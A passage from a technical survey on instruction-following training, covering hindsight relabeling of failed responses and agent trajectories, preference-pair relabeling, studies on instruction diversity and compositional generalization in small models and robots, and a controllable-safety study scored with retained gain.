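Zhang, Yao and colleagues therefore choose which failures to replay. For each of about 17,000 instructions, most with more than five constraints, the model writes six responses, and the algorithm relabels two failed ones. Early in training, the algorithm favors responses the model generated with high uncertainty, which makes the examples more varied. Later it increasingly favors responses that met most of their constraints. Code checks constraints such as length, and another language model judges constraints such as style.

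They trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On IFEval, the best other method they tried was reinforcement learning with partial credit, which brought the models to 79.1%, 77.3% and 85.8%. Relabeling brought them to 83.6%, 81.0% and 86.3%. The model that started at 83.4%, which had few failures left to learn from, improved the least.

### Writing a new task for a failed attempt

Deleting constraints works only when the directive comes as a list. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) has a language model write new tasks for failed attempts by an agent that uses websites and other software tools. It first discards attempts that crashed or contain serious reasoning errors, then summarizes what the agent achieved in the rest. GPT-4o mini writes a task that each attempt should satisfy, and a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the task against the full record of the attempt. Normally, both models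 must be confident before the task and attempt enter the training data.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts on 612 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, and kept another 200 tasks for testing. The process accepted 2,144 relabeled failures. The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model on the 200 test tasks.

| Training data | Success rate |
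|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Successful attempts only | 17.8% |
| With failures given random tasks | 20.4% |
| With relabeled failures, no confidence filter | 22.3% |
| With relabeled failures, no second model to check | 25.7% |
| With relabeled failures, full method | 26.5% |

Training on attempts labeled with random tasks still beats training on successes alone by 2.6 points, which is 30% of the full method's gain. The agent presumably still learns from those attempts how to operate a website. The other 6.1 points depend on matching the task to the attempt.

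Matching the new instructions to the right attempts mattered much more in a robot experiment. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot policy to close a microwave, a task it never completed at first. With relabeling, its success rate eventually reached 94%. When they shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts and changed nothing else, the success rate was 0%. Ding's agent had 500 correctly labeled successes to learn from, whereas this policy began with none, which may explain the difference.

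The method starts when a group of eight attempts at one instruction has a low average reward. A video-understanding model processes one failed attempt and either describes what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl", or reports that nothing of interest happened. A description becomes the new instruction, and the model scores all eight attempts against it as failure, success or unsure. All eight need the same instruction because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts within a group. If all eight fail the original instruction, they provide no training signal, but some may succeed at the new one.

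On simulated tasks, relabeling matched the final performance of ordinary GRPO with about a fifth as many attempts. A real robot that initially never succeeded at putting a green container in a bowl did so 56% of the time after 160 attempts with relabeling, and 22% without. At first it often grabbed a roll of tape regardless of the instruction, much like the policies that didn't adjust when the instruction named a different object. Relabeling rewards that movement under an instruction about tape, while the original copy of the attempt gets no reward under the instruction about the container.

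Relabeled attempts are *off-policy*, meaning that they come from a different policy than the one in training. Here the robot acted under instruction $g$, but training treats the attempt as if it had acted under $g'$. An exact correction weights each step by how much more or less probable the new instruction makes the actions so far:

$$\prod_{j\le t}\frac{\pi(a_j\mid o_j,g')}{\pi(a_j\mid o_j,g)}$$

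Here $o_j$ is what the robot observed at step $j$ and $a_j$ is what it did. In a long attempt, this product becomes too small to use. A typical ratio for one step was 0.94, and $0.94^{400}$ is about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. In the robot data, the median product was even smaller, and the computer rounded about one in six to zero. Xu, Jiang and colleagues therefore use only the ratio for the current step. This introduces some bias, because it ignores how the new instruction would have changed earlier steps, but training stays stable. The exact correction did worse than GRPO without relabeling.

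The same problem arises with text, where each token (a word or part of a word) is a step. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also use a separate ratio for each token and limit how far any one ratio can move the model. The 2023 method imitates without correction. When Xu, Jiang and colleagues adapted it to their robot tasks, it reached 1.5% success after 20 training steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method.

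### Relabeling a preference pair

The methods so far mostly relabel one response or attempt at a time. With a preference pair, one can keep both responses and write a new directive that flips the label. Suppose raters prefer a thorough 150-word answer to a 60-word one. If the new directive is "no more than 100 words", only the shorter answer complies, so the label flips. Code can count the words in both answers and set a limit between their lengths.

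But it is not obvious that the short answer should now win. If it is also inaccurate, many people would still prefer the long one, and a dataset full of such flips could teach a model to value word counts over quality. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning*, known as MAPL, raise this concern about earlier work on length limits. MAPL requires only that the new directive weaken the original preference. If $s$ is the original directive and $s'$ adds constraints that favor the losing response, the loss is

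$$-\log \sigma\Big(\big[r(s,x,y^+)-r(s,x,y^-)\big]-\big[r(s',x,y^+)-r(s',x,y^-)\big]\Big)$$

The first bracket is the winner's lead under the original directive, and the second is its lead under the new one. If the long answer originally leads by 2 points and its lead shrinks to 0.5 under the word limit, the loss is 0.20, although the long answer still wins. If the short answer instead leads by 2 points under the limit, the loss is 0.02. The loss therefore favors reversing the ranking but doesn't require it. This protects quality, but a model trained this way may treat a strict limit as a mild preference.

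MAPL also compares two directives for a single response. For example, a 60-word answer should get a higher reward under "no more than 100 words" than under "at least 100 words". A reward model can simply score both combinations and compare them. With DPO, the $\beta \log Z(s,x)$ terms no longer cancel because the two directives differ, whereas they do cancel in the loss above because each bracket uses one directive throughout.

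Sun and colleagues get around this by using the joint probability of the prompt and the response, which requires only one $Z$ for all prompts. Bansal and colleagues do the same in DOVE, their method for learning from comparisons between different instruction-response pairs. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^+,y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+,y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^-,y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^-,y^-)}\right)$$

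where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the two instructions. Joint probability brings a risk of its own. A model can lower the loss by making the winning instruction itself more probable as a piece of text, which does nothing for obedience. Ding, who also trains on pairs that share an attempt but have different tasks, uses ordinary conditional probabilities and leaves the $Z$ terms out. The pairs still seem useful, since success fell from 26.5% to 24.0% without them.

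DOVE depends on raters being able to make such comparisons and does not relabel anything. When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, raters still chose one 71% of the time. Models trained with DOVE beat those trained with DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 points on open-ended questions, measured by how often a judge preferred their output to a reference answer. However, some of the gain may come from extra labels, since DPO used only the ordinary comparisons and DOVE added a similar number of new ones.

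### Biases in relabeled data

Relabeled directives can only describe what the model already produces. If it never gives a source, no relabeled example will show how to satisfy a request for one. Ding's results are consistent with this limit. The first round of training reached 26.5%, and two more rounds, using new failures from the improved model, added 1.4 and 0.3 points. The share of failures that the process could relabel also fell, from 71.5% to 66.0%. Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that moderate randomness in the robot's actions helped, because varied failures satisfy a wider range of instructions.

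Easy constraints also become over-represented. Suppose every original directive requires formality, a word limit and sources, and the model independently meets these constraints 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. After relabeling, formality appears in 89% of the directives attached to failed responses, the word limit in 78%, and sources in 3%, so the average directive has 1.7 constraints instead of three. Training only on these examples would expose the model to fewer long directives and very few requests for sources. Keeping the original examples and favoring responses that met most constraints, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues do, reduces this bias. But the original examples provide no successful response to the hard constraint until the model produces one.

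Writing new tasks may counteract this narrowing. Ding sorted tasks into 18 types and found 14 among the relabeled failures, compared with 11 among the successful attempts. But there were over four times as many relabeled failures, so they would be expected to cover more types anyway.

When outcomes depend on chance, relabeling can give a bad choice credit for good luck. For example, a robot might be able to reach a shelf by a long route that works nine times in ten or a short one across a loose board that holds one time in ten. If the board breaks, relabeling turns the attempt into a successful example of reaching the floor, so the relabeled examples for reaching the shelf include only the short-route attempts where the board held. Among these examples, the short route never fails, and it looks better than the long one because it takes fewer steps. The original failures in the data reduce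 this error but may not remove it.

This matters more for agents and for judgments of quality than for directives about the text itself. A 45-word answer always meets a 50-word limit, but an agent might guess a web address and land on the right page, or a flawed argument might reach the correct answer. Relabeling would then present the guess or the flawed argument as an example to follow. None of the experiments above isolates this effect.

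Wrong relabels are the most direct danger, because they reward responses that don't satisfy the new directive. Human annotators judged 97% of Ding's accepted WebArena relabels valid, yet one of the paper's two published examples looks wrong. The original task was to list which of the user's open issues on a software project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them down to the 8 recent ones, and reported that none were old. The new task is to list all open issues. Both models accepted it, although the agent's final answer covers only 8 of the 11, so training on this example would teach the agent to leave issues out.

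A high average accuracy can also hide many errors on rare constraints. Suppose 1% of responses give proper sources, and a judge recognizes all of these but also wrongly approves 5% of the others. Then only 17% of the responses credited with proper sources have them, and the other 83% teach the model that it can ignore the request. The constraints that are hardest for a model are therefore likely to have the fewest and least reliable relabeled examples. Ding estimates that relabeling still helps on balance unless a wrong label does over 33 times as much harm as a correct one does good, but this estimate assumes that errors are independent of the task.

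### Tests on new directives

Two of these studies did not hold out any directives. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested new questions under the familiar request for a correct answer. Bansal and colleagues tested 500 new requests of the same kinds as in training.

The best evidence comes from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, who tested on IFBench, a set of 294 prompts with 58 constraint types meant to be new to models. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which a model met every constraint.

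| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 26.2 | 29.9 |
| DPO | 22.1 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit | 26.6 | 31.6 | 36.9 |
| Relabeling, failures chosen at random | 28.2 | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Relabeling, full method | 30.4 | 35.8 | 40.5 |

Relabeling beat partial credit by about 4 points on all three models. Roughly half of that lead remained when the algorithm chose failures at random, so the rest came from its selection method. DPO slightly lowered every score. In its training pairs, the preferred response always came from GPT-5 and the rejected one from a much weaker model. There were therefore no label flips, and a model could learn to prefer the stronger model's writing without checking the constraints.

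The gains on IFBench were much smaller than those on familiar kinds of constraint. Some of the training data came from MulDimIF, and on its test the full method gained 49, 28 and 23 points. The IFBench gains were 13%, 34% and 45% as large. The two tests differ in difficulty, so these ratios are only a rough guide to how much carries over. The paper also doesn't describe any check for overlap between IFBench's constraints and the extra ones the team generated for training.

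Ding's 200 held-out tasks involve the same websites and categories as the training tasks, so they mostly test new values and recombinations. A harder test applied the agent trained on WebArena to ToolBench, where tasks require calls to online services. It succeeded 66.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% after training on successful attempts alone and 44.6% without training. The result with random tasks suggests that some of this gain may reflect better tool use in general.

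The evidence for robots is limited. The robot's initial demonstrations did not include the green container task, but the robot then practiced it, so its 56% success rate on that task does not measure how well it follows instructions it wasn't trained on. In a separate test, Xu, Jiang and colleagues trained policies on one set of simulated tasks and tried them on eight instructions with new tasks and scenes. Relabeling did better than GRPO on five, equally well on two and worse on one. If the two methods were equally good, relabeling would win at least five of the six untied comparisons about 11% of the time.

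## How many directives and which combinations training must include

Relabeling makes training directives easy to add, but a thousand new ones may not help much if they are all similar. Controlled experiments can separate the effects of the number of directives, the number of examples, and the way directives are combined. The cleanest experiments use artificial tasks and models trained from scratch, because nobody knows exactly which directives appeared in a large language model's pretraining data.

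### The number of distinct directives

*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) reduces instruction following to replacing letters. The model receives a rule $x \to y$ and a string, and must replace the first occurrence of $x$ with $y$. For example, the rule "an → ot" turns "banana" into "botana". The rule corresponds to the directive and the string to the request.

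One study trained small GPT-2 models on a million examples each and varied how many different rules those examples contained. With 100 rules, each rule had 10,000 examples, and with 100,000 rules, each had 10. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized to unseen ones, generalization jumped at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always generalized, even when each rule had only a handful of examples.

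The likely explanation is that a model can memorize what to do for each of a few directives, treating them like code numbers. With many directives, the general procedure is presumably easier to learn than a separate response to each one.

The figure of 400 is specific to this setup. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), the same authors varied how often $x$ occurred in the training strings, then tested on strings where it occurred 1 to 20 times. The table gives accuracy on unseen rules.

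| Occurrences of $x$ in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| Mixed (1, 5, 10, 15 and 20) | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

A model trained on 500 rules and varied strings did better than one trained on 1,000 rules and only single occurrences. Varied requests can therefore make up for some missing directives, though the models trained on 200 rules failed regardless.

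An uneven dataset can also lower the effective number of rules. When a few of 1,000 rules took up most of the examples, accuracy on unseen rules fell steeply because many of the other rules appeared too rarely to help. With 10,000 rules, the same imbalance did little harm. Relabeled data, where easy constraints outnumber hard ones, may therefore still work if the total number of directives is large.

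Training on a large number of rules did not help if they all followed one pattern. Zhang, Wang and Charton built three families of rules, from repeated letters (such as "aaabbb"), repeated blocks ("abcabc") and mirrored blocks ("abccba"). Models trained on one family learned new rules of the same kind but scored zero on less restricted rules. Mixing the first two families did not help, but mixing all three gave high accuracy with 5,000 rules, though not with 500. The 2,560 safety directives in the first section, which come from ten templates and eight risk categories, may be closer to one family than to thousands of unrelated rules.

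*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a similar result by Goddard and colleagues, who trained transformers on linear functions and measured the variety of the functions as an angle. The models failed on functions outside the training range until this angle reached about 120 degrees, above which they handled the full range. So variety can have a threshold separate from the one for number.

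### Tests on pretrained language models

Pretrained models can already replace substrings, so Zhang, Wang and Charton gave Llama-2-7B the harder task of replacing one word with another and encrypting the new word by shifting its letters. After fine-tuning on few instructions, the model succeeded only when the right answer was to leave the sentence unchanged. After fine-tuning on more instructions, it could replace and encrypt words correctly.

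The longest version of *Only-IF* (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 50,000 examples of algebraic rewriting. Accuracy on unseen rules rose with the number of training rules, even though each rule had fewer examples. The study also tested ordinary instruction data. With 20,000 problems in mathematics, code and logic, the model averaged 25.3 on instruction following, and doubling this data gave 24.0. Replacing half of the original 20,000 problems with OpenOrca, a broad collection of instructions, gave 43.9. Variety may explain the improvement, but OpenOrca may also contain more instructions like those in the test.

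These experiments date from 2024, and later work on other models has had similar results. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports that training on a larger and more varied set of constraints helps models follow unseen ones. For image generators, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that the number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the number of images.

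The clearest later test of training with an instruction that never varies comes from Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025). In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, they fine-tuned language models to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When told to use other symbols, such as the numbers 1 to 4, the models usually complied early in training. As training went on, they returned to the old commands, and success fell to nearly zero.

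Lin and colleagues then showed the models the new instructions but scored the old commands as correct. Success was almost as high as on the original task, so the models could still solve the puzzles but were not following the new instructions. To remedy this, the researchers replaced the four commands with random words in every training example and stated their meaning in the prompt. Models trained this way handled unseen symbols much better, with little change on the original task. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original one also helped, but less than varying the instructions. DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model may therefore be a weak substitute for varied directives.

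### A bound for new combinations

Even when every part of a directive is familiar, there may be too many combinations of parts to train on them all. Three factors with four values each give 64 combinations, and ten such factors give over a million. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how many combinations a robot needs in training.

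They write an instruction as a list of parts, $l = (l_1, \dots, l_n)$, such as an object, a container and a button. Let $p$ be the distribution of training data and $q$ the distribution of test data. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and $M$, the gap $\Delta$ between average test loss and average training loss satisfies

$$|\Delta| \le M\Big(\underbrace{\|q(l_i)-p(l_i)\|_1}_{\text{marginal}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{l_i\sim p}\|q(l_{-i}\mid l_i)-p(l_{-i}\mid l_i)\|_1}_{\text{compositional}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{l\sim p}\|q(z,a\mid l)-p(z,a\mid l)\|_1}_{\text{context-action}}\Big)$$

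Here $l_i$ is any one part of the instruction, $l_{-i}$ is the rest, $z$ is what the robot observes and $a$ is its action. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap.

Suppose $l_i$ is the object. The marginal term is large if the test objects were rare or absent in training. The compositional term is large if familiar objects come with unfamiliar containers and buttons. The context-action term measures whether the same full instruction leads to different situations or calls for different actions in the test than in training. For a directive such as "formal, no more than 50 words", the three terms would correspond to unfamiliar tones, unfamiliar pairings of tone and length, and a change in the requests or in what counts as a good response.

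### Covering every pair

The main experiment used a simulated task called Pick-Place-Press. The robot picks up one of four objects, puts it in one of four containers and presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. Every training set included each object, container and button at least once, so no part was new in the test. The total number of demonstrations was the same for every training set.

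| Training tasks | Loss on training tasks | Loss on unseen combinations | Success on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00648 | 0.03421 | 0.83% |
| 8 | 0.00663 | 0.01548 | 23.93% |
| 16 | 0.00667 | 0.00756 | 82.29% |

With four tasks, the loss on unseen combinations was over five times the training loss, but with 16 it was only 13% higher. Loss on the training tasks hardly changed, so it did not reveal the failures on unseen combinations.

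For training sets of the same size, the robot generally did better on new combinations that contained more pairs from training. Each task has three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button). Wang and colleagues therefore built a set of 16 tasks that contains every pair exactly once. One way to make such a set is to number the objects, the containers and the buttons from 0 to 3 and keep the tasks whose three numbers add up to a multiple of 4. Any two numbers then determine the third, so no pair appears twice. A smaller set could not contain every pair, because there are 16 pairs of object and container and each task includes only one of them.

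Training on this 16-task set gave 78.2% success on the other 48 tasks, while training on all 64 gave 78.6% overall. When demonstrations were scarce, the 16-task set did better than the full one, probably because each task had more demonstrations. Success was much lower in a test with human demonstrations. After training on 9 of 27 combinations, the robot succeeded 11.67% of the time on those nine and 12.96% of the time on the rest. Success didn't drop on new combinations, but it was already so low that it couldn't have dropped much.

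The result does not prove that an exact pairwise design is better than every other choice of 16 tasks, since 16 tasks also gave the 82.29% in the table. The design had a clearer advantage over random choices of tasks when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a sparsely trained robot on 16 or 32 further demonstrations.

With four tones, four lengths and four layouts, 16 combined directives would be enough to cover every pair of values from different factors, instead of all 64. The reduction is greater with more factors: for five factors with four values each, 16 combinations out of 1,024 can still cover every pair. In preference training, the rejected responses also need to vary. If every response rejected under "formal, no more than 50 words" is both informal and too long, a model can learn to check only one of the two. The data should include some rejected responses that are formal but too long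 and some that are short enough but informal.

### Missing skills or missing control

A robot trained on only four tasks might fail on new combinations because it never learned the separate skills properly, or because it cannot select them from an unfamiliar instruction. To distinguish these explanations, Wang and colleagues trained a robot on the "diagonal" tasks, which pair object 0 with container 0 and button 0, object 1 with container 1 and button 1, and so on. It succeeded 0.4% of the time on the other combinations. After they fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success on those combinations rose to 54.7%. A robot trained from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse.

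This suggests that the robot had already learned most of the skills but could not select them. However, the 54.7% does not measure generalization to unseen combinations, because fine-tuning included a demonstration of each one. Fine-tuning also lowered success on the four original tasks, and it made a robot that had started from the 16-task set worse on new combinations.

If language models behave similarly, adding a few combined directives could repair a dataset that contains only separate ones. A model's failure on a combined directive would also be weak evidence that it lacks the capability, even if it looks that way.

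### What the bound can predict

One can calculate the compositional term for Pick-Place-Press from the formula, taking the object as the fixed part $l_i$ and testing evenly on all 64 tasks. Each object then has 16 equally likely pairings of container and button. If training includes $k$ of these for each object, also in equal shares, the term is

$$k\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{16}\right) + (16-k)\,\frac{1}{16} = 2\left(1-\frac{k}{16}\right)$$

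The diagonal set ($k=1$) gives 1.875, and the 16-task set ($k=4$) gives 1.5. The marginal term is zero in both cases because every object is equally common in training and testing. The context-action term is zero too if the same planner produces all the demonstrations.

Both values are too large to guarantee anything. Since every loss lies between 0 and $M$, two average losses cannot differ by more than $M$, so any bound above $1 \times M$ adds no information. The bound does not rule out complete failure for a training set that in practice works almost as well as all 64 tasks. To bring the term below 1, training would need more than half of the pairings for each object. The result is even less useful if the test contains only unseen combinations, because training and test combinations then never overlap and the term is 2 for every training set.

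The formula also does not account for which pairs the training set covers. In a different set of 16 tasks, each object could appear with each container while each container always goes with the same button. The compositional term would still be 1.5, whichever part one holds fixed. Yet a robot could learn to choose the button from the container and ignore the instruction about buttons, and it would then fail on every new combination. The bound helps sort failures into three kinds, but the evidence that training should cover pairs comes from the experiments.

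### Parts that depend on each other

In Pick-Place-Press, the right way to press a button does not depend on the object. Wang and colleagues also designed a task whose parts interact. The instruction names a first object, a second object and a container for the second object. The robot must put the first object in any container except that one, so where that object can go depends on a later part of the instruction.

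They kept the number of training tasks at 12 and varied how many of the 12 possible pairings of first object and second container those tasks included. With more pairings, the robot succeeded more often on new combinations and put both objects in the same container less often. With only four pairings, it also picked up the right object less often, probably because the first and second objects were too strongly correlated in training. The sets with fewer pairings gave better results on the training tasks, so a developer who checked only the training tasks would choose a dataset that generalizes worse.

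Directives interact in similar ways. "Give a source for every claim" and "no more than 50 words" together require a response to make very few claims, though neither directive requires this alone. "Formal" and "use bullet points" interact much less. If the robot result carries over, training should prioritize combinations whose directives change each other's meaning.

Breaking the task into stages helps only when the parts are independent. Wang and colleagues tested a policy that receives only the instruction for the current stage. In theory this removes the compositional term from the bound, and in Pick-Place-Press the policy did well on new combinations after sparse training. In the dependent task it could not know which container to avoid, and more training coverage could not fix that. A language model that revises a draft for one constraint at a time could have the same problem, for example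 if it writes six claims before it considers how to fit six sources into 50 words. Decomposition can still work very well when subtasks are separable. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained systems to split long tasks into familiar calls to a language model, and training on short tasks carried over to tasks 2 to 64 times longer.

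### Combinations that are new only in name

A combined directive can be absent from training and still require no new behavior. A model trained on "formal, no more than 50 words" may already satisfy "formal, no contractions, no more than 50 words", because formal writing usually avoids contractions. Success on the longer directive would then be poor evidence that the model can recombine directives.

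In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of string functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Different sequences can have the same effect. For instance, removing repeated letters and then sorting gives the same result as doing those steps in the opposite order. Models trained only on final outputs seemed to generalize when the test sequences had equivalents in training, but accuracy dropped to nearly zero when they had none.

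Under their broad definition, two sequences are equivalent if their outputs match on at least 1% of inputs, so the strict test also excludes sequences that only slightly resemble the training ones. Still, the difference is large enough to cast doubt on earlier successes with random splits. The effect also appears in the pretrained model Llama 3 8B, which became much better at predicting the output of programs in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, when its fine-tuning data included equivalent compositions.

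Accuracy also fell steadily as functions' positions or neighbors departed from those in training, even in models that learned to write out each intermediate result. A model may therefore handle a word limit less well at the beginning of a directive if the limit always came last in training. Shuffling the order of constraints would be an easy precaution, except where their order changes the meaning.

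### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

The training method might also affect recombination. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate a correct output token by token, with GRPO, which rewards complete outputs. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on four established tests. In SCAN, the model must produce the actions that carry out a command such as "jump twice and turn left". In COGS, it must produce the logical form of a sentence, and in GeoQuery and CFQ, a database query that answers a question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct outputs. For the GRPO results shown, the reward was 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else.

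| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, GRPO | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

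GRPO scored higher in every comparison, usually by 1 to 4 points. Its largest gain was on longer outputs in SCAN, where both methods still failed most of the time. A more detailed reward that gave credit for correct parts and structure produced similar results overall. Training was unstable without a supervised warm-up, so the GRPO models started from one. The gains therefore come from adding reinforcement learning to supervised training.

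Most of the improvement came from choosing better among outputs the model could already produce. On the longer SCAN outputs, the supervised Llama model solved 11.0% of problems on its first attempt and 23.8% at least once in ten attempts. GRPO raised the first figure to 18.6% but left the second unchanged. Fu and Liu also found that when the supervised models were wrong, their outputs contained more of the fragments that were common in training, and GRPO reduced this tendency.

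DPO also moves probability between responses, so it may have a similar limit. If a model sometimes satisfies two constraints together, preference training can make such responses more common. If it never does, the preferred responses have to come from another source, such as a stronger model or a human writer.

Lin and colleagues question whether reinforcement learning has any inherent advantage over supervised training. In their tests, supervised training with varied instructions and written reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning, both on new instructions and on harder puzzles. But the reasoning examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The results do suggest that a training method can look worse than it is if the instructions never change.

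### From small models and robots to pretrained language models

A model trained from scratch learns only from its training data, so its success on an unseen rule must come from generalization. For the same reason, the amount of training data it needs is a poor estimate of what a language model needs. Wang and colleagues' robot had a pretrained image encoder, but it received each part of the instruction as a token whose meaning it had to learn from demonstrations. A language model's pretraining data probably includes "formal" and "no more than 50 words" together, so the model should need fewer examples to learn the combination. None of these experiments used preference pairs, so they don't establish a minimum number of directives for preference training.

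Narrow training can still damage a pretrained model's abilities, as the Sokoban experiment shows. Training on only a few combinations carries the same risk. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained robot policies to put colored cubes on colored plates. The demonstrations covered only the four pairs with matching colors, such as the blue cube on the blue plate, and the test covered the other 12 pairs. The table gives success rates.

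| Policy | Matching pairs, full fine-tuning | New pairs, full fine-tuning | New pairs, LoRA | New pairs, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100.0% | 8.4% | 46.3% | 84.2% |
| π0 | 100.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 64.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 72.1% |

LoRA changes the pretrained vision-language part of the policy through a small number of added weights. It preserved much more ability to recombine in π0.5 but not in the other two policies, so light fine-tuning does not reliably protect this ability. CRAFT is the paper's own method. On a real robot, a policy with ordinary fine-tuning picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

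Adding wordings or demonstrations helps less. *RoboFollow* (2026) reports tests of π0.5 at three levels of novelty. Going from one to five wordings of each instruction raised scores from 72.8% to 79.0% at one level and from 41.5% to 53.0% at another, but left the third at about 32%. Doubling the demonstrations per task raised all the scores but barely changed the gaps between familiar and new conditions.

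Language models may do better than these robots because they write their responses with a pretrained network. Even in a pretrained robot policy, the part that produces movements usually starts with random weights and learns only from demonstrations. Xu, Zhu and colleagues trained this part on images and actions first and introduced instructions later. When an instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, their best version succeeded 12% to 62% of the time, depending on the suite, compared with at most 1% for π0.5. The two policies differ in other ways, but the result suggests that an untrained output component causes part of the problem.

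CRAFT's solution is also easier to apply to text. It keeps the image from one demonstration but changes the instruction to a new combination, then takes the training signal from another demonstration that shows the skill the new instruction requires. On the real robot, this raised success on new pairs from 9 of 60 attempts to 43 of 60. With preference data, one can relabel existing response pairs under new combinations of familiar constraints. A pairwise design could determine which combinations to add, leaving the others for testing.

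## Fine-tuned language models tested on held-out directives

The experiments with robots and artificial tasks suggest that a fine-tuned language model should follow directives well when they are close to its training data, and less well when they involve new kinds of rule. To check this, a study has to score the model before and after training, on both trained and held-out directives. Few studies report all four scores. The best set comes from *Controllable Safety Alignment*, in which Zhang and colleagues trained models on safety configs, directives that list the kinds of risky content a model may produce.

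### Five risk categories in training and three held out

Zhang and colleagues grouped the requests from two safety datasets by topic, had a language model summarize the risks in the largest groups, and edited the summaries into eight categories: financial crime, discrimination, violence, drugs, privacy violations, sexual misconduct, weapons and other harms. The ten templates can express any of the $2^8 = 256$ subsets of these categories. Under one template, which defines each listed harm, the model may relax its safety constraints for those harms but must remain safe in all other categories.

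If no training configuration allowed any of the three held-out categories (weapons, drugs and sexual misconduct), only $2^5 = 32$ subsets of the other five categories remained, so training included at most 320 of the 2,560 possible directives.

The team sampled four subsets for each of about 40,000 requests. Candidate responses came from GPT-4o and from a copy of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned to refuse much less often. A GPT-4o judge listed the risks in each response, and the team set the small, medium and large penalties at 0.1, 1 and 3:

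$$\text{error} = 0.1\,n_{\text{allowed}} + 3\,n_{\text{disallowed}} + 1\,[\text{request not addressed}]$$

Here $n_{\text{allowed}}$ is the number of risk categories in the response that the config allows, and $n_{\text{disallowed}}$ is the number that it forbids. The preferred response in a pair must contain no disallowed risk and have a lower error than the rejected one. Suppose someone asks for a fight scene between two rivals, and both scenes below count as addressing the request.

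| Response | Error if nothing is allowed | Error if violence is allowed | Error if violence and discrimination are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Violent scene | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Violent scene with ethnic slurs | 6 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

The scene with slurs ranks above a refusal only under the third config, where it still ranks below the scene without slurs. The model therefore learns to tolerate allowed risks without seeking them out.

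The test has eight configs with 400 requests each. Five use only trained categories. The other three allow drugs, sexual misconduct, or weapons together with violence. One can treat these as new values of a familiar factor, which is a fairly mild kind of novelty because the template is familiar and the directive defines the new category. The model only has to extend a familiar kind of permission to content it probably knows from pretraining. A new kind of rule, such as one with exceptions inside a category, would be a harder test.

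### Retained gain

A GPT-4o judge rates each response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the rating counts as negative if the response contains a risk the config forbids. The controllability score is the average of these signed ratings over all responses. A fully helpful and safe response contributes 1, a fully helpful but unsafe one contributes −1, and a refusal contributes 0. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

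| Model | Configs with trained categories | Configs with held-out categories |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given the config | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| Untrained, given the config and five examples | 0.217 | 0.141 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.408 | 0.293 |

The fine-tuned model's score is 28% lower on the held-out configs, but this drop isn't strong evidence of a failure to generalize. The untrained model's score halves on the same configs, even though all the configs were equally new to it, so the held-out part of the test must be harder for other reasons. One likely reason is that 32% of its requests ask for a mixture of allowed and forbidden content, compared with 17% in the other part.

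*Retained gain* corrects for this by comparing improvements instead of scores:

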